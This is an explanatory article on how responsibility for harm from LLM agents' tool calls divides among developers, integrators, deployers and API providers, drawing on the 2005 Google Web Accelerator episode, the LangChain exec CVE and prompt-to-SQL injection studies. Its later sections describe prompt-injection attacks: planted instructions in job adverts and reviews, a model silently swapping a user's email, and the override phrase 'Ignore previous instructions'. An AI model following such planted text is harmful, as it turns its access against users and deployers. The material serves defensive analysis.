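# Who is responsible when a language model's actions cause harm: the model, the integrating system or the API

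## How a prompt becomes a side effect, and who controls each step

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own it can misinform a reader, but it cannot delete a file or send a payment. To make such actions possible, software companies connect models to other programs that treat some of the output as instructions. A mail server might then send a message, or a database might erase a table. Each of these actions is a side effect, meaning a change outside the model. When a side effect does damage, several companies have usually contributed to it, and they may disagree about which of them is responsible.

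One view is that the root cause is the software that carried out the harmful request, or the system that gave the model access to that software. The opposing view is that the companies that make language models share the responsibility, because the models make harmful requests far more frequent and far easier to produce. Both views depend on facts about who does what between the user's prompt and the harm.

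Four parties are involved. The model developer trains the language model. The integrator builds a product by connecting the model to tools. The deployer is the business or person that puts the product to use and gives it access to data and accounts. The API provider runs the service that the product calls, and decides what a call can do. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a model developer sells its own coding assistant.

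### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of a small accounting firm types "clean up the old test files" into an assistant that has access to the firm's online storage. She chooses the words, and only she knows which files she means. Her firm, the deployer, decided earlier which folders and accounts the assistant could use.

The assistant is a program that the integrator wrote. It sends her sentence to the model along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, which formally lists the arguments the tool accepts. The model may reply with a tool call, which is structured text that names one of the tools and fills in its arguments, here perhaps `delete_file` and the path of a folder. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". Anthropic's Claude models receive the schema and, later, the result,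 but never the code behind the tool. Such a model cannot tell whether `delete_file` moves a folder to a recycle bin or destroys it, unless the description says so. The model's developer controls its training, and through it how often the model picks the wrong folder, but cannot see what the firm keeps in storage.

The tool call goes back to the integrator's program, which turns the text into an action. OpenAI's *Function calling* lists five steps: send the model a prompt and a list of tools, receive a tool call, execute code "on the application side", send the output back, and receive either a final answer or more tool calls. A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and carries out the tool calls it writes. (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which also requires an agent to keep track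 of its state from turn to turn and pursue a plan.) One sentence from the employee can set off dozens of tool calls that she didn't write and may never see.

When the model calls a tool to search the web, fetch a web page, run code or search for tools, Anthropic's servers normally execute the call before the integrator's program receives the answer, so Anthropic, the developer, performs the integrator's step as well as its own.

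Where the integrator's program executes the call, the integrator can put a check in front of it, such as a rule that rejects deletions outside a test folder or a dialog that lists the files and waits for the employee's approval. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends such a dialog but does not require it. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the standard that governs tool calls, states that programs on the integrator's side "SHOULD" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, while servers, the programs that offer the tools, "MUST" validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. The standard's maintainers reported that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

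Finally, the integrator's program sends the request to the storage company's API with a token, a secret string that proves the caller is authorised. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a common kind, the bearer token, as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. The API rejects the request if the token has expired or been revoked, or if the request goes beyond the token's scope, the set of operations the token permits. Otherwise, the API serves the request without checking who composed it or why.

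The API provider cannot look that up in the conversation either, because Model Context Protocol keeps the full conversation with the integrator's program by design, and servers receive only the context they need. Even the work of distinguishing agents from people is unfinished. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a project whose aims include helping access systems make that distinction. According to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a web page from NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, the centre has published a summary of the comments it received and is still asking for more.

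The employee knows what she meant, the integrator's program holds the conversation, and the storage company knows whether it can restore a deleted folder, but nobody has all of this information when the folder is deleted.

The standard precaution against such gaps is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. The firm could give the assistant a token that covers only the test folder, provided that the storage company offers tokens that narrow and not just tokens for the whole account. Least privilege is harder to apply to agents. Booth and colleagues pose as an open question how to set it when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions the agent will need.

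### Contributing, preventing and paying

Calling a party "responsible" for harm can mean that it contributed to the harm, could have prevented it, or owes compensation for it. Different parties can be responsible in different senses. In the accounting firm's case, for example, the model might choose the folder with the clients' tax records, the integrator's program might run the call without asking for confirmation, and the storage company might erase the folder immediately and permanently.

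Everyone in the chain contributed to the loss, including the employee with her vague instruction, but not everyone could have prevented it. The storage company could have kept deleted folders for thirty days, the integrator could have shown a dialog, and the firm could have kept its own backup. The developer could have made the mistake rarer but not ruled it out. Some legal proposals would assign the loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

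Laws and contracts determine who owes compensation, and that party may not be responsible in either of the other two senses. The clients hired the accounting firm, so they will probably claim against it, even though it wrote none of the software. The firm may then seek damages from the integrator, but their contract may cap them at a few months' fees. The firm may have no contract with the developer. The model helped cause the harm, but it has no assets and is not a party to any contract, so a company or a person has to make any payment.

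Much of the disagreement over AI agents arises because people switch between these senses of responsibility. "The model did it" is a claim about what contributed to the harm, while "the API should never have allowed it" is a claim about what should have prevented it. Both can be true of the same deletion, and neither establishes who should pay for the damage.

### The API argument and the reply

The argument against the API is that a bearer token gives every holder the same powers, so a tired employee, a buggy script or a thief could have sent the same destructive request. On this view, an API that destroys a firm's records on one well-formed request was unsafe before anyone connected a model to it, and it stays unsafe if the model is removed. Fixing the API protects the firm against every caller, including future models.

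A permission check in ordinary code is also more reliable than training, because it gives the same answer every time, while training only changes the odds that a model writes a harmful call. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) therefore concludes that a model may propose a database query, but a validator and a policy engine (a program that applies fixed rules) should decide whether it runs. The survey also notes that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. This extends the argument to the integrator, who gave the model that access.

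According to this reply, the weakness came first but did almost no harm while almost nobody triggered it, so leaving it alone may have been sensible for years. An API provider whose callers were careful programmers had little reason to build an undo. Then models arrived that produce the triggering requests in bulk. Booth and colleagues expect that the scale and range of automated actions could "increase exponentially" with agents. Triggering the weakness also takes less skill now. An outsider with no token and no programming skill can use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. When the model follows them, the agent becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, using its legitimate authority for someone who has none.

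A developer that trains a model to operate computers can foresee that customers will use it to act on their own systems. Anthropic, for example, tells programmers that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own published tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer.

Another objection to the API argument is that often nothing in a request would let the API recognise it as unsafe. Chu points out that agents can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, none of them harmful alone. Model Context Protocol makes the same point about a tool that searches a user's emails. The tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session, and the provider of the email tool cannot see those. This is a serious problem for the argument when applied to API providers, but much less of one when applied to integrators, whose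 programs have access to every call in the session.

### Expected loss

Both arguments concern the size of a product:

**expected loss = number of requests × share that are unsafe × share of those carried out × loss per event**

Here, an unsafe request is one that would cause harm if the receiving system carried it out. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the factors interact.

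Suppose people send an API 1,000 requests a month, of which 1 in 100,000 is unsafe. The API carries out every request, and each unsafe one costs $1 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1/100,000 × $1 million, or $10,000 a month. If agents take over the work and send 50,000 requests a month, of which 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, the unchanged API will carry out an average of five unsafe requests a month. The expected loss rises to $5 million a month, 500 times as much.

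Making the model ten times safer reduces the monthly loss to $500,000. Its calls are then as reliable as people's requests were, but the loss is still fifty times the loss from people's requests because the program makes fifty times as many. Better training cannot remove this remaining difference, which comes from the integrator's and deployer's decision to let a program act so often. If the API provider instead adds an undo that works in 99 of 100 cases, the average loss per event falls from $1 million to $10,000 and the monthly total falls to $50,000, even with the original model.

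| Expected monthly loss (invented figures) | Deletion is permanent | An undo saves 99 cases in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People send the requests | $10,000 | $100 |
| Agents send the requests | $5,000,000 | $50,000 |

The table also shows why people looking for a single root cause keep disagreeing. Someone who takes permanent deletion as given reads down the first column, sees the loss rise from $10,000 to $5 million, and blames the agents. Someone who takes the agents as given reads along the bottom row, sees that an undo would have avoided $4.95 million of the loss, and blames the API. Both calculations are correct. Because the factors multiply, whichever change is made last, starting from the $100 cell, appears to cause about 99 per cent of the increase. Choosing which factor to hold fixed requires a judgement about what each party could reasonably have expected of the others, and disputes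 such as the one over the deletion of the production database at the company PocketOS depend on that judgement.

Each factor also depends on more than one party. Both the developer and the integrator can lower the unsafe share. OpenAI advises programmers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the program supplies the order number to a refund tool, for example, the model cannot get it wrong. The share carried out depends on the integrator's dialogs, the API's checks and the scope of the deployer's token. The loss per event depends on the provider's undo function and the deployer's backups.

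The right-hand column of the table does not apply when an agent leaks a secret. A storage company can reverse a deletion by keeping a copy of the data, but no API provider can retrieve a secret once an outsider has it. If the secret is a token, its owner can revoke it, but that does not recover whatever the outsider took in the meantime. Other secrets, such as a medical history, cannot be reissued. Leaks therefore have to be prevented through the other three factors, before the data leaves.

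The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets servers label their tools as read-only or destructive, and a program may skip the confirmation for a read-only tool from a server it trusts. Model Context Protocol stresses that these labels are hints, that an untrusted server can label its tools falsely, and that firm guarantees require controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions. Even an accurate label does not help much when a tool reads a private file, because that is a read-only operation. The danger arises when the same session also contains text from a stranger and a way to send data out. The integrator's program can watch for that combination and require a person's approval for every outgoing message once the agent has read something from an untrusted source.

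## Google's Web Accelerator and the delete links of 2005

Labels for read-only requests are much older than language models. Browsers and websites communicate through HTTP, and every HTTP request starts with a method, a word that identifies the type of request. GET requests a page, POST submits data for processing, such as a completed form, and DELETE requests that something be removed. In 2005, many websites deleted data in response to GET requests, and a new Google product, Google Web Accelerator (GWA), sent GET requests that no user had asked for. People lost data, and web developers argued over whether Google or the websites were responsible.

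### Safe methods

In HTTP, a method is "safe" if it only retrieves information. The standard in force in 2005 was RFC 2616, one of the numbered "requests for comments" in which internet engineers publish their standards. The programmer Bicking quoted the disputed passage in *GWA and RFC 2616*. According to the passage, GET and HEAD, a variant of GET that returns no page content, "SHOULD NOT have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval". Some servers will act on a GET anyway, but under the RFC the user "cannot be held accountable" for the effect because the user never asked for it.

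This convention lets programs send GET requests freely. A search engine can follow every link on a public site without asking permission first. But if a website deletes things in response to a GET request, the program sending it cannot distinguish that request from a harmless one.

RFC 2616 excuses the user without naming anyone else as accountable. Another sentence in the same passage says that software makers, because their programs represent the user, should take care that the user knows about any action with an unexpected significance. Google could cite the passage to argue that a GET is not supposed to be an action at all, and its critics could cite it to reply that GWA's users did not know what it was doing on their behalf.

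### Disappearing pages

People installed Google Web Accelerator (GWA) to speed up their browsing. While someone read a page, the program downloaded the linked pages in advance (prefetching) so that the next one would appear immediately.

In early May 2005, customers of the software company 37signals reported that pages were vanishing from Backpack, its online organiser. The company's developers found the cause on 5 May, and Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, explained it the next day. Google Web Accelerator (GWA) was following every link on a page, including links such as "delete this". Password protection did not prevent this, because GWA worked inside the customer's own browser and had access to the same pages as the customer.

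Many sites used JavaScript, code that runs in the browser, to show the message "Are you sure you want to delete this?" when a person clicked a delete link. GWA requested the link's address without a click, so the message never appeared, and the server carried out the deletion without checking for a confirmation. A confirmation that exists only in the client (the program that sends the request) doesn't protect the data, because another client can skip it.

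In comments under the post, one reader reported losing sales leads from his company's database, and another could not stay logged in to his webmail because GWA kept following the "sign out" link. Others failed to reproduce the problem. One tested GWA on administration pages with delete links and lost nothing, and another found that it fetched a link only after he had held the mouse over it for half a second. A third suspected that Google's servers had shown one customer a stored copy of another customer's page, and that a person had then clicked "delete". David Heinemeier Hansson, a developer at 37signals, insisted that GWA followed all ordinary links except those to encrypted pages. The evidence for the basic mechanism is good, since 37signals traced it on its own servers, but the post gives no count of the lost pages.

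### Google or the websites

Sivonen (2005), writing on a mailing list about new web standards, argued that delete links were "objectively wrong" under RFC 2616, so Google could follow them without being responsible for the side effects. He added that delete links mislead people as well as programs, because users expect following a link to be harmless but know that pressing a button may change something.

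In *Breaking the Web We Have*, Bicking blamed GWA, regardless of who had followed the specification more closely, because the sites had worked until it arrived. In his reply to Sivonen, *A thought* (2005), he added that most web developers, including Google, used such links, and that they had poor alternatives in HTML, the language of web pages. Without JavaScript, only a form could send a POST, and one form could not sit inside another. A developer who wanted a small "delete this address" control in the middle of an address form therefore had no clean way to build it.

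Bicking's readers replied that the address form could contain an extra button for each deletion, or the link could lead to a confirmation page whose button sent the POST. Bicking answered that old applications were hard to convert and that an extra page was a nuisance where a deletion could be undone. Those objections concern effort and inconvenience, and a few hours of a programmer's time seems justified to avoid losing a customer's data. His email example was stronger. Opening a message is a retrieval, but it also marks the message as read, and nobody wants to submit a form to read each email, so the standard gave developers no sensible option for such cases.

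A third position relied on the standard's wording. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, noted that RFC 2119, which defines the capitalised terms in such standards, allows exceptions to SHOULD NOT for valid reasons, provided that the developer has weighed the consequences. Willison thought a login page was reason enough, and so did Hansson, since search engines' crawlers had never been able to get past one. Earlier versions of the HTTP standard were stricter. RFC 1945, in the copy at Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, states that GET "should never" take an action other than retrieval, and the same site's copy of RFC 2068 uses the same phrase.

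Within hours, Willison's readers convinced him that delete links were dangerous even without GWA, because a hostile website can make a visitor's browser send a GET to another site where the visitor is logged in. The hostile page might use the delete link as the address of an image. The browser acts as a confused deputy, just as an agent does when it follows instructions in a stranger's email. Later that evening Willison learned that POST does not stop this attack either, since a hostile page can also submit a form. Keeping GET requests free of side effects helps prevent accidental deletions, but a site needs other defences against attackers.

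His retraction is strong evidence for the API argument. The weakness existed before GWA, and an attacker could have exploited it. Still, Bicking was right that customers' pages began to vanish only when a popular program started triggering it automatically.

An anonymous reader of Signal v. Noise asked whether anyone expected tens of thousands of developers to follow every rule all the time. Google could change one program, which probably made it the cheapest cost avoider for the immediate damage. But that change would protect websites only against GWA, while a site that stopped deleting on GET would also be safe from every later prefetching program.

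Another reader, Jacob Harris, pointed out that GWA multiplied the requests each user sent, which would be a problem even if every GET were harmless. He asked the others whether their sites could handle twenty times the traffic overnight. Google alone caused this increase in the number of requests, which is a term in the expected-loss formula.

### The standard after 2005

Later versions of the standard mostly supported Sivonen's position. The RFC Editor (2022) announced the current version, RFC 9110, in June 2022. Its final draft, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2021), defines a safe method as one whose meaning is essentially read-only. If the server does something more, the client "did not request that additional behavior and cannot be held accountable for it".

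RFC 2616 had excused the user, but RFC 9110 excuses the client, which includes programs like GWA. The new wording was already in RFC 7231, which RFC 9110 replaced. Rose quoted it in a 2017 mailing-list discussion and suggested it was there because a client cannot know what the server is doing.

Fielding also gives site owners the duty that RFC 2616 had left unassigned. If an address such as `page?do=delete` performs an unsafe action, the owner MUST disable that action for GET requests. This removes the loophole that Willison had found in SHOULD NOT. The draft also names prefetching as one of the activities that safe methods are meant to allow.

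The client is protected only when it makes "reasonable use" of a safe method, which should not cause harm or place an unusual burden on the server, so Harris's complaint about traffic would still stand. HTTP's standards are also agreements among engineers about how programs should behave, and they do not determine who owes compensation when a program breaks them.

### What Google and the websites changed

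37signals changed its code to block GWA's advance requests without waiting for Google to act. GWA marked these requests with a header, an extra line that read "prefetch", and the new code refused any request with that line. The company published the method so that other sites could copy it, and Bicking posted an equivalent rule for Apache, a common web server. This defence worked only as long as Google kept sending the header. On 6 May someone who signed as "Google" commented on the Signal v. Noise post that an update had fixed the problems, but did not explain how.

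In October, Bicking (2005) complained in *Google at it again* that the new version of GWA was worse than the old one and that Google had apparently dropped the header, which would have disabled the websites' defence. He softened his criticism a little in the comments because the new version no longer fetched links with a question mark in the address, and sites often put commands after a question mark, as in `page?do=delete`.

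Google's help page confirmed this. Deaton (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, quoted the page to fellow developers of the blogging software WordPress. Google cited the HTTP standard for the principle that GET requests have no side effects, then said that "in practice" GWA skipped encrypted pages and addresses containing a question mark. Mozilla had been at least as careful before the dispute began. Its browser skipped the same two kinds of address and, with few exceptions, prefetched only pages that a website had marked for prefetching.

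So Google kept its reading of the standard but stopped relying on it. The new rule was a guess about how developers write addresses, and the accelerator would still have followed a link such as `/notes/12/delete`. The rule also gave websites less reason to fix their delete links, and a fix made only in one client can leave a site vulnerable to the next. WordPress deleted posts in response to GET requests, as one of its developers pointed out in the same discussion. Deaton concluded that the project did not need to worry for now, and asked whether it should comply with the standard at all.

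### WebGPT and the limits of following links

In 2021 the convention about GET became part of the safety case for a language model. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser, and called the result WebGPT. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues list the commands the model could write. It could search with Microsoft's Bing, follow a link by its number, scroll, find or quote text on a page, go back, and finish. The program around the model ignored any other output, and in the evaluations it allowed at most 100 actions per question.

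The researchers rated the risk from side effects as very low because the model could only send searches and follow existing links, and seemed far too weak to escape those limits. With access to forms, they noted, the model could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it had happened to do this, training would probably have reinforced the behavior.

Following a link sends a GET, while submitting an edit to Wikipedia takes a POST. WebGPT's restriction therefore depended on websites following the HTTP convention, and many still log people out or change data on a GET. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that following links "can have side-effects", but considered the model nowhere near capable enough to exploit them dangerously. That is a weak reassurance, because people lost their notes to GWA even though it had almost no capability and only fetched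 links mechanically.

A better reason to think WebGPT was safe is that it stayed out of people's accounts. It could not fill in a form, so it could not log in, and as Signal v. Noise had observed in 2005, it is hard to destroy anything on a public page. Draft guidance at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes HTTP's standards, recommends both precautions for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and similar services. It says crawlers should mainly use GET, use other methods only by agreement with the site, and not try to get past a login. GWA followed only the first precaution, since it used GET but worked on pages behind a login.

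Nakano and colleagues argued that the burden of proving safety should grow as more capable models get access to the web. The GWA precedent is a much weaker defence for the many agents that now have logins, can fill in forms and can send any request an API accepts. Under HTTP's rules, a client is not responsible for side effects it did not request, but an agent that sends a DELETE, or calls a tool named `delete_file`, has requested the deletion. Sivonen's argument for Google applies to the makers of an agent only where the label or description of a call hid what the call would do.

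### Labels for dangerous calls

Before an agent's program sends a call, it has to decide whether to ask a person for confirmation. OpenAI provided a label for this purpose in GPT actions, a feature that let customers connect custom versions of ChatGPT to outside services. Whoever wrote the API description for ChatGPT could add the field `x-openai-isConsequential` to each operation. If the field was true, ChatGPT asked the user for confirmation every time. If it was false, ChatGPT still asked, but the user could click "always allow" to stop further requests.

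When the field was missing, ChatGPT used the HTTP method instead, treating GET requests as inconsequential and all others as consequential. By default, it would have wrongly treated a delete link like those of 2005, which sent GET requests, as inconsequential.

The fallback can also treat harmless requests as risky. Developers often send long search queries by POST, because HTTP gives no general meaning to data in the body of a GET request. ChatGPT would then ask the user to confirm a search, and people who repeatedly approve harmless requests tend to stop reading them. RFC 10008 addressed this problem in June 2026 by adding QUERY, a safe method whose requests can carry a body. QUERY is the first new standard HTTP method since 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026). An agent's program will benefit only where API providers adopt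 it.

The Model Context Protocol's hints do not depend on HTTP methods, and their defaults are more cautious. If a server leaves a tool unlabelled, the client should assume that the tool can make changes, possibly destructive ones. Servers can also mark a tool as idempotent, meaning that repeating the same call has no further effect, so a client can safely retry the call after a lost connection.

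Because a hostile server can mislabel its tools, the specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That rule addresses dishonest labels but not honest mistakes like the wrong label on 37signals' delete links. An API provider can reduce the reliance on labels by enforcing them, for example with a token that permits only reading. If an agent then calls a tool wrongly labelled as read-only, the API returns an error and leaves the data unchanged.

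## LangChain and databases that run model-written queries

A developer can label a tool read-only because the tool does the same kind of thing on every call. Some interfaces instead accept whole programs, so the effect of a call depends entirely on the text sent to them. Examples include Python's `exec` function, which runs any Python code it receives, and databases that accept queries in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing stored data. By 2023 programmers were connecting language models to both, often with LangChain, an open-source framework of components for building applications with language models.

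### The flaw in the maths component

LangChain's component for arithmetic questions, LLMMathChain, prompted the model to write Python code for the calculation and passed the reply to `exec`. Anyone who could influence the prompt could try to make the model write unrelated code, which `exec` would run with the application's permissions. That code might be able to read the application's files and passwords.

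The flaw is listed in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a public list of known software flaws, each numbered so that people can check whether their version is affected. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), LLMMathChain "allows prompt injection attacks that can execute arbitrary code" in LangChain up to version 0.0.131. The entry doesn't name a language model. Its vendor, product and version fields all read "n/a", so only the quoted sentence links the flaw to LangChain.

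CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. An attacker would need no account and no action by a victim, and could take complete control. CISA classified the flaw as one in which a program passes output to another component without neutralising the parts that component treats as commands. In February 2025 it listed no known exploitation. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls this mistake "improper output handling" in its list for language-model applications and lists prompt injection separately.

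A CVE entry identifies the software that contains a flaw, but it does not settle who caused a particular loss or who should pay for it. Still, this entry supports the view that the integrating code was at fault, because the flaw could be fixed there. LangChain's developers later rewrote the component to pass the model's reply to numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions. A calculator doesn't need to run arbitrary programs, so users lost little from the change, and it applied whichever model they used.

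However, the catalogue is designed for flaws that exist in one version of a program and can be fixed in the next. A model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions doesn't fit that format well, so the fact that the entry doesn't list a model is only weak evidence that the model's developer did not contribute to the problem.

LangChain's mistake was common. Tong Liu and colleagues traced paths from user input, through a model, to functions that execute code. According to *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026), they reported 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the flaws received CVE numbers.

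### SQL injection and the parameterised query

Databases had a similar problem long before language models. Suppose a library's website lets readers search for books by author, and the program inserts whatever a reader types between two quotation marks:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

When a visitor searches for O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, and the database parses the rest of the name as part of the command. This only causes an error message, but an attacker can enter text that forms a working command after the apostrophe. This attack, called SQL injection, works because the database receives the programmer's words and the visitor's words as one string.

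The cure is the parameterised query, also known as a prepared statement. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the name separately:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database fixes the structure of the command before it processes the value, so it treats O'Brien, or anything an attacker types, only as a name. The programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks or guess which characters are dangerous.

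Prepared statements work because a programmer writes everything except the values. A model connected to a database often writes the whole query, basing its structure on the user's question. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore consider prepared statements necessary for values that users control, but insufficient when the model generates the structure. A harmful query may also contain nothing malformed to neutralise. If a visitor asks for every customer's email address, the model can write the same valid query it would write for the site's owner. The query is harmful only because of who asked, which its text does not show.

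An integrator can still use the older fix, parameterised queries, if it gives up some flexibility. It can write a set of these queries, offer each one to the model as a tool, and let the model choose a tool and fill in the values. The library's chatbot could then search by author or year, but it could not answer a question that nobody had planned for. To allow unplanned questions, an integrator has to limit what any query can do, however it is worded.

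### Prompt-to-SQL injection in 2023

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a visitor could use a chatbot to attack its own database. They built a small job-listings site with a LangChain chatbot and used models from 2023. When a user asked for the best-paid jobs in London, LangChain sent the model the question and a description of the database's tables, ran the query the model wrote, and returned the results for the model to phrase as an answer. The chatbot's connection to the database could read, change and delete everything. The researchers conceded that granting this much access was naive, but it made the model the only safeguard.

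With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot ran any query a visitor asked for. The researchers deleted the table of users, changed a phone number and read out every user's details. They then added rules to the prompt. One rule required the model to write only queries that read data and to answer "REFUSE" to anything else. Telling the model to ignore its instructions failed, but a more elaborate message still got the table deleted. Another rule restricted visitors to their own records, but a visitor could get around it by claiming to be someone else.

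The researchers also placed instructions in a job advert, which the model later read while answering another user's question. In one version, the chatbot falsely reported that there were no jobs. In another, it replaced a user's email address with the attacker's, a step towards taking over the account, and then answered the original question without mentioning the change.

Pedro and colleagues ran each of their seven attacks 30 times with GPT-3.5. Every attempt succeeded, except that the false "no jobs" answer appeared only 60 per cent of the time on a chatbot that could run several queries per question. The team then tried the attacks on six other models. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run the multi-query chatbot. Nearly all the attacks worked on the other four, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The email attack failed on GPT-4, which generally took more elaborate prompts to manipulate.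 PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then revealed this in their answer or kept repeating the change. The researchers attributed this to trouble with complicated instructions, not to the models detecting the attack.

They also tested four defences on a more realistic application, an online bookshop with about 212,000 books and two million reviews.

| Defence | Harm it prevented | Main limit |
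|---|---|---|
| A database role that can only read | Deleting or changing data | The chatbot can still read other users' records |
| Rewriting each query to cover only the user's own records | Reading other users' records | A programmer must list every sensitive table and its conditions |
| Putting the user's own records in the prompt beforehand | Reading other users' records | Long prompts cost more, and models accept a limited amount of text |
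| A second model that checks query results for planted instructions | False answers and changes caused by planted text | An attacker may be able to fool the second model too |

Together, the defences stopped all seven attacks. But the researchers reran only their existing attacks, so the result does not show how well the defences would work against an attacker who knew about them and adapted.

To see how query rewriting works, suppose user number 5 asks for everyone's email address and the model writes `SELECT email FROM users`. The rewriting program turns this into:

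`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

The user then receives only their own address. Rewriting took about 0.002 seconds on average, while the second model took about 0.4 seconds and could still make mistakes. PostgreSQL, the database Pedro and colleagues used, can restrict a role to particular rows, although they treat database permissions as applying only to whole tables. An integrator can therefore use the database to do some of the rewriting program's work.

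Neither database roles nor query rewriting prevented the false report that there were no jobs. The query was legitimate and the database returned the correct result, but the model misreported it. A stricter database would have made no difference, which limits the argument that the interface is the root cause.

### Newer models in a flawed application

In a paper published in August 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques like those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models without success. They found that phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" no longer overrode the models reliably. The paper covers eight classic web flaws, including SQL injection. In their analysis, the model usually gives attackers a new route to an existing flaw in a component that trusts the model's output.

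Their experiment used web requests instead of SQL. They built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket site with an assistant whose only tool sent a GET request to any web address the model supplied. The same machine ran an administrative interface that accepted requests only from the machine itself. An outsider could not reach the interface directly but could get the assistant to do so, which made the assistant a confused deputy. The interface also deleted users in response to GET requests, the same mistake that caused Backpack's customers to lose pages in 2005.

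In April 2026 the researchers tested seven models, attempting each attack ten times. The first four attacks in the table came from a chat user. The last came from a planted review, after the researchers added a list of permitted addresses to the assistant's prompt.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Find services on the machine | Read user records | Change or delete data | Same, with an empty reply | Planted review, stricter prompt |
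|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was identical for every model, yet five models changed or deleted data in all ten attempts and two never did. This is good evidence that model developers can affect how much harm a flawed application does. It also shows that an integrator's choice of model affects how much risk it takes on.

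Zero successes in ten attempts is weaker evidence of a model's resistance than it seems. The researchers did not tailor their prompts to the models that resisted. They also made all ten attempts in one conversation, and Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter as the conversation went on, so the attempts were probably not independent. Even ten independent attempts with no successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of about one in four.

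The stricter prompt stopped every attack made directly through the chat on all seven models. For attacks through planted reviews, successes fell from five in ten to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to all ten on Llama. The increase for Llama is hard to interpret because the researchers had also changed the planted text to claim that the internal address was on the permitted list. Still, the ten successes show that a list of permitted addresses in a prompt can fail completely.

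The same list in the application's code would apply whatever the model produced. The assistant could supply an event's name and the application could build the address itself, so no wording would lead to the administrative interface. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian rank such checks as the most important defence and warn integrators not to treat a model's refusals as a security guarantee.

### Attacks in plain language

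An ordinary SQL injection takes some skill, because the attacker has to find an unprotected field, work out how the database is organised and write text that forms a valid command. In the tests by Pedro and colleagues, the attacker only had to ask the chatbot in English to change John Doe's phone number. The model wrote the SQL, and LangChain had already given it the names of the tables and columns. Far more people can write such a request than an injection, so this is the best evidence in these experiments for the reply to the API argument.

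Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case outside the laboratory in which a shop's public chatbot gave a visitor other customers' email addresses and shipping details when the visitor asked for them by order number. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the system behind the chatbot never checked whether the visitor owned the order. The missing check was an old kind of flaw, but the chatbot let the public exploit it through conversation.

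Integrators want the model to turn plain language into SQL, so the developer cannot remove that ability without removing the product. The developer can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, but a request to delete a table may be legitimate when it comes from an administrator, and the model has only the text to judge from. The integrator decided to let text from strangers reach the database with the application's full permissions, when it could have chosen a read-only role. On this evidence, the developer shares responsibility for how easy the attack is, but the integrator has most of the responsibility for how much damage it does.

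### Who checks the commands that MCP launches

In 2026 a similar dispute arose over operating-system commands. An MCP server often runs on the same machine as the program that uses it. To start the server, the program passes a command to one of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), which are code libraries. The SDK runs the command and exchanges messages with the server through its standard input and output ("stdio"). If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after running the command.

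The security company OX Security called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that some products let users supply the launch command through a settings page or a network request, so an outsider could run commands on the product's own servers. OX reported doing this on six live services. The company, which sells software that detects the problem, counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

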